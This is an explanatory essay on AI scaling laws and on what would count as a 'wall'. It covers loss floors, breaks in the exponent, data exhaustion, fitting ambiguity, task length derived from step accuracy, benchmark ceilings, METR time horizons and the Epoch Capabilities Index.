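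Davidson thinks this bias is small when AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, which is probably how they measure progress. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. With only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2026 methods match what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain without extra compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson wants companies to publish data that would let outsiders make this comparison, which would be more informative than arguing over decades-long averages.

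### The case for repeated efficiency doublings

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) distinguishes "logical compute", the arithmetic that a standard version of a model would need, from the time and electricity a developer uses. The energy required is the logical compute divided by an efficiency term. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, sparse architectures and faster software all raise that efficiency, so a developer can move further along the same scaling law without using more energy.

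Lu then holds the yearly resource budget constant and lets efficiency double β times a year. Adding up the compute produced over t years gives

C(t) = C₀ · (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β · ln 2))

where C₀ is the compute that the budget would buy in a year at the initial efficiency. Lu uses an exponent of 0.063. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, the formula removes 25% of the excess loss in the first decade and 20% of the remainder in the second. With constant efficiency, total compute grows by the same amount each year, and the cuts are 14% and then only 4%.

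This is the calculation for the third developer in the table above, and it supports Lu's conclusion as long as the budget is constant. So far, though, spending on training has grown much faster than chip performance per dollar, so bigger budgets account for most of what Lu attributes to efficiency. Efficiency doublings become essential once developers can no longer afford exponential growth in spending. Lu also acknowledges that AI has no agreed rate for such doublings. The paper's examples range from 0.75 doublings a year for training image classifiers between 2012 and 2019 to 4.1 a year for the price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level between 2022 and 2024, and Lu warns that the two aren't directly comparable.

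### Altman's logarithm and Moore's law

In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the log-linear version of the argument, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. Taken literally, this means diminishing returns, since each equal step in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources needed for the step before. But Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because, he argued, the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially.

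The argument depends on that claim about value, and the essay offers no evidence for it. The essay also gives no unit of intelligence, so nobody can test whether intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources. The closest thing to a test is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, as a logarithm of exponentially growing resources would. But it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, so the slope depends on the training method as well as the resources.

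Computer chips are an earlier case of steady output from exponentially growing input. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the total relevant research spending of semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers.

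That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each researcher had stayed as productive, the growth rate of chip density should have risen 18-fold too, but it hardly changed. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research put the total decline between 8-fold and 26-fold. Crop yields followed a similar pattern, growing by about 1.5% a year while research effort increased between 3-fold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and on what counts as research.

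Chipmakers therefore had sharply diminishing returns for more than four decades and kept up their pace by adding researchers. AI developers are doing something similar with compute, but much faster. Chip research grew 18-fold in 43 years, or about 7% a year. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases 18-fold in less than two years, so Moore's law is only weak evidence that AI developers can sustain that growth for decades.

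## What would count as a wall: floors, breaks and exhausted inputs

Slower growth in inputs delays progress but does not change the curve of loss against compute. Stronger claims about a wall concern the curve itself. Someone who says that scaling has hit a wall may mean that the loss is nearing a floor, that the exponent has dropped, that a new model did worse than forecast, that the training data has run out, or that extra compute no longer helps at all. Only the last would stop the loss from falling.

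### The floor in the Chinchilla law

On logarithmic axes, the total loss curve gradually flattens as it nears the floor, while the excess loss above the floor stays on a straight line. The floor exists because parts of any text are unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor can only spread its probability over the likely names.

The best-known estimate of the floor comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the equation

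L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the floor. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues later trained.

When a compute budget C is split optimally between parameters and tokens, parameters grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and tokens as C^(a/(a+b)), according to Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The parameter and token terms of the loss then both shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so ab/(a+b) is the exponent that links excess loss to compute.

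Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They had no table of the original results, so they reconstructed data for 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, with each loss accurate to within about 0.01.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
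| Model-size exponent a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Data exponent b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent ab/(a+b) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess loss | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The published values fitted the recovered runs badly for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping criterion before the fit was finished. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

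The early stop also explains why the original study reported an implausibly narrow interval for the exponent for the best model size. The interval was only 0.001 wide, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from another of the original graphs and found an interval more than forty times wider. Both checks still supported the study's main practical conclusion, that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate.

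The estimate of the floor changed more. It is 0.12 higher in the replication, with a standard error of 0.03. For the Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, the unrounded original law gives a loss of 1.92 and the corrected law gives 1.97. The loss above the floor is 0.23 under the original law and 0.16 under the corrected one, so fixing the fit removed almost a third of the improvement that seemed to be left.

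When a model's loss is near the floor, a large cut in excess loss can be a small cut in total loss. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.69, its excess loss is 0.31. Halving that excess takes about 90 times the compute and lowers the total loss to 1.845, a drop of about 8%. With the replication's values, halving the excess takes about 50 times the compute and lowers the total loss by less than 5%.

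A floor also makes the exponent seem to shrink when researchers fit a power law to the total loss. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post, rewrites the original Chinchilla law in terms of compute alone. The table uses that formula, and its last column gives the exponent researchers would get by fitting a pure power law to runs near each budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Apparent exponent |
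|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.61 | 0.054 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.018 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.009 |

The first value is close to the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. A pure power law extended from there would predict a loss of 1.59 at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the floor. A laboratory relying on that forecast would see its model reach only 1.91 and conclude that scaling had broken down, even though the excess loss had followed the same law throughout.

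### Whether a floor on loss is a ceiling on ability

The floor is the part of the loss that comes from things no predictor could know, so reaching it would take a great deal of ability. If a text states a difficult mathematical problem and then gives the answer, the answer adds no true unpredictability, because it follows from the problem. A model at the floor would have to assign the right answer a probability close to 1, which many human readers could not do.

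Important abilities may also account for very little of the average loss. If one token in a thousand depends on a certain skill, and learning it raises a model's probability for those tokens from 1% to 99%, the average loss falls by only 0.0046. From a starting loss of 2.0, that is a drop of less than a quarter of a percent, which could easily be missed.

There is a real limit to what a model can learn from a particular text. Once the model predicts the text as well as possible, more pretraining on similar text can't improve its predictions. Predicting the text also doesn't reward every ability. To predict games between weak chess players, a model has to predict their mistakes, and finding better moves doesn't help. Developers can get past this limit with different data or with RL that rewards good moves directly.

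The fitted E is also only an indirect measure of how unpredictable text is. It is the loss that remains when researchers extend a particular equation to infinite parameters and data, so it can include errors that a different architecture would remove. It applies only to one kind of test text, so the losses below 1 that OpenAI measured on its own code don't contradict a floor of 1.69 or 1.82 on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

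### A break in the exponent

A break is an amount of compute around which the exponent changes. If the exponent becomes smaller, the excess loss still falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the line is shallower. If the exponent dropped from 0.154 to half that value, halving the excess loss would take about 8,100 times the compute (90²) instead of 90 times.

Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves of this kind. With a single break, it can be written as

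L(C) = E + k · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The break is at compute d. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1, and the excess loss falls with exponent c₀. Well above d, the bracket is close to (C/d)^(1/f). Raising that to the power −c₁f gives (C/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is, and a very small f produces a sharp corner.

The formula also allows c₁ to be positive. If c₀ is 0.154 and c₁ is 0.077, the curve gets steeper after the break, and halving the excess loss then takes only 20 times the compute. If c₁ is negative and larger in size than c₀, the loss starts to rise. Unlike an ordinary power law, the formula can therefore describe double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or its training set grows.

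Breaks towards faster progress are common at the start of a curve. 机器之心's *刚刚，翁荔博客上新* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, describes a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues that divides learning curves into three regions. With very little data, a model does only slightly better than guessing, and the curve is nearly flat. A power-law region follows, and then the curve flattens again as it nears the floor. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that the simplest formulas can't reproduce the flat start. Someone who measured only the flat start would mistake it for a wall, because the fastest improvement comes right after it.

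Because the formula is this flexible, a good fit proves little. Each break adds three adjustable numbers, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with enough segments can fit any smooth function. They argue for their formula on the grounds that it also accurately predicted results left out of the fit. But a break barely affects runs far below it, so a straight line through a laboratory's existing points doesn't rule out a break at ten times its largest budget.

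Some formulas can't represent a curve that steepens. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares training algorithms with a "broken power law" that adds two ordinary power laws to a shared floor. If both terms are positive, the faster-shrinking one dominates first and the slower one takes over later, so the fitted curve can only become shallower, even if the measured one steepens.

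An apparent break can also come from the training setup. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the disagreement to three details: whether to count the computation in the network's last layer, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to retune the training algorithm for each model size. After correcting these, they obtained Hoffmann's result. A setup that suits small models better than large ones will change the slope of the whole curve, and changing the setup between generations of models can create a break in it.

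### Results worse than the forecast

A single new model may perform worse than the extrapolated law predicted, which puts its point above the line on a plot of loss. This is the weakest candidate for a wall, because one point doesn't show whether the exponent has changed, the whole curve has shifted or something went wrong in that run.

A poor split between parameters and data is a common cause. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla used roughly the same compute for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, according to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese summary of Weng's essay. The replication's law gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and it implies that a well-balanced run would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Among the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues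 recovered, five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and the law did not fit them.

A model can also fall short of a forecast because the forecast was wrong. A laboratory that had used the original, badly fitted Chinchilla law would have expected a loss of 1.92 from a model for which the corrected law predicts 1.97. It could have spent months looking for the cause of a shortfall that came from the program used to fit the law.

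Training more models at nearby sizes helps separate these cases. If the new results form a line parallel to the old one, the latest models waste a constant proportion of their compute, and further scaling is as effective as before. If the gap widens with compute, the exponent has fallen or the forecast left out a floor.

### Running out of data

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, further compute has to go into a larger model or more epochs (passes through the same text). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which unique text is fixed and compute is unlimited.

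Making a model larger doesn't reduce the data term B/D^b, which is 0.075 with the replication's values and 1.4 trillion tokens. As the model grew, its loss would therefore level off at 1.89 instead of 1.82. On a plot, that level would look just like a floor, but training on new text would lower it.

Repeating the text helps, but less each time. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that the value of a repeated token decays exponentially, so each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. If, for illustration, each pass were worth 90% of the previous one, four passes would be worth one pass through 3.4 times as much fresh text, and even endless repetition would be worth no more than one pass through ten times as much. The loss in the example above would then level off at 1.85.

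Their law treats excess parameters similarly. It therefore favours spending extra compute on training smaller models for longer, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey.

A law in which repetition always helps a little can't describe overfitting, in which a model trained on the same text too many times memorizes it and gets worse at predicting new text. In 2026 Lovelace and colleagues added an overfitting penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compared formulas with and without such a penalty on models trained with a mixture of natural text and rewritten versions of it. Those with the penalty explained about 96% to 99% of the variation in loss, and those without it explained only 62% to 87%.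 The runs didn't determine how quickly the penalty grows with the number of repetitions, and forecasts depend heavily on that rate.

With a fixed training recipe, the penalty eventually outweighs the benefits, and more compute raises the loss. That would be a worse wall than a floor. But Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, attribute this prediction to the fixed recipe. They trained models of different sizes on fixed sets of text and adjusted the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorization. The best weight decay rose steeply with both the number of epochs and model size.

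They also used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several models. One version uses copies of a single model saved at different points in one run, so it needs no extra training compute. With both changes, the loss kept falling as compute increased on fixed data. They use their formula to recommend ever larger models as well as more epochs, in contrast to the 2023 law.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports settings that stayed within 0.01 of the best loss on each type of extrapolation tested, including one to 16 times the compute used for the fit. In a much larger extrapolation, to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, its formula recommends an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters in total as the 250 billion the Chinchilla law would recommend. This figure is very uncertain because some of the experiments behind it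 used only 50 million tokens. The paper also cites earlier work that casts doubt on whether ensembling is the best use of compute.

There is stronger evidence that loss can keep falling on repeated text than there is about how far it can fall. DeepTech深科技 reports that Weng warns the repeated-data laws of Muennighoff and Lovelace are empirical fits without an established theory. A plateau on repeated data may reflect a shortage of text, a training recipe designed for fresh text, or both. Retuning the recipe takes fewer resources than getting more text, so it makes sense to try that first.

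If chips or money run out, nobody trains the next model, so the curve ends without changing shape.

### A true halt

A true halt would mean that the loss stops falling at some finite amount of compute, so the curve becomes a horizontal line on any axes. A power law with a floor never does this, because every doubling of compute still removes the same share of the excess loss. Caballero and colleagues' formula produces a halt only in the special case where c₁ exactly cancels c₀ and the break is perfectly sharp.

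A halt would be hard to tell from slow progress. Under the original Chinchilla law, doubling compute beyond roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by less than 0.02, which is Kaplan and colleagues' estimate of the random variation between runs. The variation may be smaller for large models, but two runs could easily show no improvement even if one used twice the compute of the other. Convincing evidence of a halt would require several well-tuned models over at least a tenfold range of compute, with enough fresh data for all of them. Even then, the loss might start falling again, as it does after the flat start of many learning curves.

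### Why a few points don't identify the curve

Suppose a laboratory trains five models over a hundredfold range of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.84, 2.67, 2.51 and 2.39. These numbers are invented. Three laws describe them about equally well:

- a pure power law, 3.00 · C^(−0.05)
- a power law with a floor, 1.51 + 1.50 · C^(−0.115)
- a logarithm, 2.99 − 0.31 · log₁₀ C

| Compute | Measured loss | Power law | Power law with a floor | Logarithm |
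|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| 3.2 | 2.84 | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 32 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 2.37 |
| 10,000 | – | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.13 |
| 100,000,000 | – | 1.19 | 1.69 | 0.51 |

Each law stays within 0.02 of every measurement, so ordinary noise could account for the differences. The forecasts soon diverge, and they differ even more on how much compute a given loss would require. A loss of 1.75 would take 10,000 units of compute under the logarithm, 48,000 under the power law and 8.3 million under the law with a floor. A loss of 1.50 would take about a million units under the power law and would be impossible under the law with a floor. The laboratory could test which law holds by training a model with 10,000 units, where the forecasts are 0.14 apart, but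 that would take 100 times as much compute as its largest model so far.

The same problem occurs even when everyone agrees on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei's *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examined the usual way of fitting the Chinchilla law, in which a program starts from many guesses for the law's five constants, improves each guess step by step, and keeps the one with the smallest error. They then searched for other values that fitted the same runs at least as well. On four real sets of training runs, the resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 when extended to 300 times the largest run.

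Some of that range arose because the program didn't find the best fit, and its error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But better optimization doesn't remove the ambiguity. In an artificial dataset, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave results that differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of forecasts instead of a single curve. Their algorithm divides the possible values into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes that can't contain a good fit. The remaining fits give guaranteed limits on the forecast, provided the formula is right.

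*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation of how fits go wrong. According to DeepTech深科技, readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the amount of noise and the range of runs in the fit, and see small changes produce very different forecasts.

The invented laboratory's results show how precision affects the measured exponent. With losses recorded to two decimal places, the exponent is 0.048 between the first two models and 0.043 between the last two. With losses rounded to one decimal place, those exponents would be 0.060 and 0.035, which would look like a serious break. The choice of compute range also matters, because a floor makes the apparent exponent shrink as compute grows.

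The table sets out what each kind of wall would look like on logarithmic axes, given enough well-measured runs.

| Kind of wall | Signature on a plot of loss against compute | Often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Total loss bends gradually towards the horizontal; excess loss stays on a straight line | Any power law drawn on ordinary axes; a shortage of fresh data |
| Break to a smaller exponent | Excess loss continues on a shallower straight line | A floor left out of the fit; a change in training setup; an input slowdown on a chart against dates |
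| Results worse than the forecast | New points lie above the extrapolated line | A badly fitted or rounded law; one run with a poor split between parameters and data |
| Exhausted data | Loss levels off above the floor or rises, and falls again when developers add fresh text | Overfitting caused by a recipe designed for fresh text |
| True halt | Loss stays exactly constant beyond a finite amount of compute | Gains smaller than the noise between runs; a temporary plateau |

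## How the choice of measure decides whether returns look diminishing

Floors and breaks are features of loss curves, but people care about what a model can do, so they plot measures such as its test scores, the length of the tasks it can finish or the revenue it brings in. All of these may rise whenever the loss falls, yet their curves can have very different shapes.

The made-up laboratory's loss falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. Each increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, but lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount. If the laboratory instead reports one divided by the loss, its score rises by 0.05 with the first tenfold increase and by 0.10 with the fourth, so its returns seem to accelerate. All three measures rank the models in the same order and contain the same information.

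Any score that keeps rising with compute can be rescaled so that its curve is straight, steepens or flattens. If the score is y = f(C), where C is compute, applying the inverse of f to y gives C, which plots against compute as a straight line. Squaring that result gives a curve that steepens, and taking its logarithm gives one that flattens. "Diminishing returns" means that the curve flattens, so the claim has no content until someone names the measure and gives a reason to care about equal steps on it.

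If the loss stopped falling altogether, every measure that depends only on the loss would stop improving too. Diminishing returns are different, because they can appear on one such measure and not on another.

### Step accuracy and task length

Suppose a task consists of n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps the model completes half the time:

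H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. The next tenfold increase, to about 6,931 steps, takes only another 0.09 points.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If task length starts at one step and doubles every period, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, which looks like a slowdown on a chart of accuracy.

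When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, −ln(p) is almost equal to e, so H ≈ 0.693/e. If the error rate falls as a power law of compute, e = e₀ · C^(−α), then

H ≈ (0.693/e₀) · C^α

Task length therefore grows as a power law with the same exponent. If compute also grows by a factor of g each year, task length after t years is

H(t) = H₀ · g^(αt)

which is exponential growth. The next table starts with an error rate of 10% per step and uses an exponent of 0.154, the Chinchilla law's exponent for excess loss. Nobody has shown that step errors follow the same exponent, so the numbers are only an illustration.

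| Compute | Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Steps completed half the time | Steps gained per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | – | 6.6 | – |
| 10 | 93.0% | 3.0 | 9.5 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 95.1% | 2.1 | 13.7 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 1.5 | 19.7 | 0.0067 |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 1.0 | 28.3 | 0.00095 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds less accuracy but more steps than the one before. But the last column falls about 350-fold, so the return on each further unit of compute diminishes even when measured by task length. That return would grow only if the exponent were above 1, so that errors fell faster than compute rose. The formula turns shrinking yearly gains into growing ones, but with an exponent of 0.154, doubling the task length still takes 90 times the compute, the same as halving the error rate.

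A floor on the error rate also puts a ceiling on task length. If the error rate could never fall below 0.1%, task length could never exceed 693 steps, however much compute a developer used.

### An experiment with long, easy tasks

Sinha and colleagues also measured how far models get on a task that is trivial at every step. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so the models' failures were in execution.

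Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, so a test of single steps would have shown almost no benefit from a larger model. But the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, although the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

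In a second test, they asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn and looked for the longest list each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. With reasoning before the answer, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula held, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. The three models would look almost the same on a chart of step accuracy, even though GPT-5 could handle lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

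### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that models neither correct their mistakes nor make more because of earlier ones. The running-total experiment contradicts this. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' chat histories to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. The higher that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even to models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected.

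A step can also get harder because the task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. Later experiments suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate 31 percentage points lower on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

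Other effects work in the opposite direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls pⁿ only a baseline, since an agent that recovers from a mistake can still finish the task. An agent that caught and repaired nine out of ten errors would complete tasks about ten times as long. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that long outputs depend on a few decision points, because only 5% to 10% of tokens need distant context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate of decay was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, across 10,664 runs. In the other eight, success fell after a threshold or dropped suddenly.

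The compute needed to double task length depends heavily on how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose the probability of completing n steps is exp(−e · n^k). With k = 1, this is almost the same as assuming independent errors. Failures become rarer as the task goes on if k is below 1, and more common if k is above 1. Task length then grows as C^(α/k), where C is compute. With α at 0.154, doubling task length takes 90 times the compute if k is 1, about 15 times if k is 0.6 and about 850 times if k is 1.5. Task length still follows a power law in every case, provided k stays the same from model to model.

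Toby Ord has estimated both versions for software tasks, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate per minute fitted the data about as well as the usual curve. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had put k below 1 for every model. Most values were around 0.6 and had changed little over the years, which suggests that newer models improved mainly by failing less often at every stage.

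Zhao shows that these fits can't show whether failures become rarer within a task. If half of all tasks have a step accuracy of 99% and the other half 90%, with independent errors, average success is 63% at 10 steps and 31% at 50. A constant failure rate fitted to the 10-step figure would predict 10% at 50 steps. The failure rate seems to decline because almost all the successes at 50 steps come from the tasks with 99% step accuracy. The explanation matters for deriving task length from step accuracy, but not for predicting how often a model succeeds at a given length.

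### Tests with a maximum score

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. This can't go above 100%, so a rising score has to flatten eventually. The next table shows four invented models, each making half as many errors as the previous one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and the last column treats each question as one step of a longer task.

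| Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | – | 6.6 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.75 | 13.5 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 0.72 | 27.4 |
| 98.75% | 1.25 | 0.71 | 55.1 |

The percentage flattens, the log-odds rise in an almost straight line and the number of steps steepens.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, infers a limit to scaling from scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shukla draws an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla uses as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Accuracy is rising by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, and by less than one point at about 10²⁷. Shukla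 concludes that scaling alone won't lead to general intelligence.

Two models can fix the position and steepness of an S-shaped curve, but they can't show that the curve is S-shaped. The flattening was built into the curve before Shukla added any data. The essay reports that several other families of curves gave similar results at high compute, but those curves also level off, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The slopes also don't fit the stated limit very well. Adding them up beyond 90% gives about nine more points, for a final score near 99%, which is about the maximum possible on the test.

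The exponent is wrong as well. Shukla takes 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla law it is the exponent for parameter count. The compute exponent is 0.154, which lies outside the essay's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. This mistake makes compute look more effective than it is, so correcting it would slow the approach to the ceiling and would not strengthen the case for scaling.

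The fit does support the smaller conclusion that MMLU-Pro has little room left to distinguish strong models. A harder test is needed to tell whether the next model will be much better at harder work.

### Time horizons

Measuring progress by task length avoids a fixed maximum, at least as long as researchers can keep adding longer tasks. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on each task, run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve for the probability of success P on a task that takes people t minutes:

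ln(P / (1 − P)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The time horizon is h, since P is one half when t equals h. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the test suite had 228 tasks and that GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes.

The doubling every seven months between 2019 and 2025 amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year, so returns over time do not look diminishing on this measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found rapid progress in the skills that matter for AI research and reported that those skills were getting harder to measure.

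The simple chain from loss to task length predicts much slower growth than a doubling every seven months. With compute growing fivefold a year and an exponent of 0.154, task length would double only every 2.8 years. For task length to double every seven months, step errors would have to fall with training compute with an exponent of about 0.74. Even if better methods raised the growth of effective compute to 15-fold a year, the exponent would still have to be about 0.44. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the excess loss does, or most of the growth in task length comes from something other than pretraining, such as RL and longer reasoning.

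Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

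METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

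The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If so, the benchmark trend overstates the growth of horizons on real work as well as their length.

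### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then converts the difference between them into an expected benchmark score with the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Because the function works in log-odds, the index can keep rising as models approach 100% on an old benchmark, provided harder ones replace it. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the current scale.

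The index's straight-line rise since late 2024 is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. METR's formula represents a model's ability as log₂ h, where h is its time horizon, so steady growth in ability means exponential growth in h. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes the charts of the index and of time horizons as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Someone can therefore make the same progress look steady or explosive by choosing whether to plot the logarithm of the horizon or the horizon itself.

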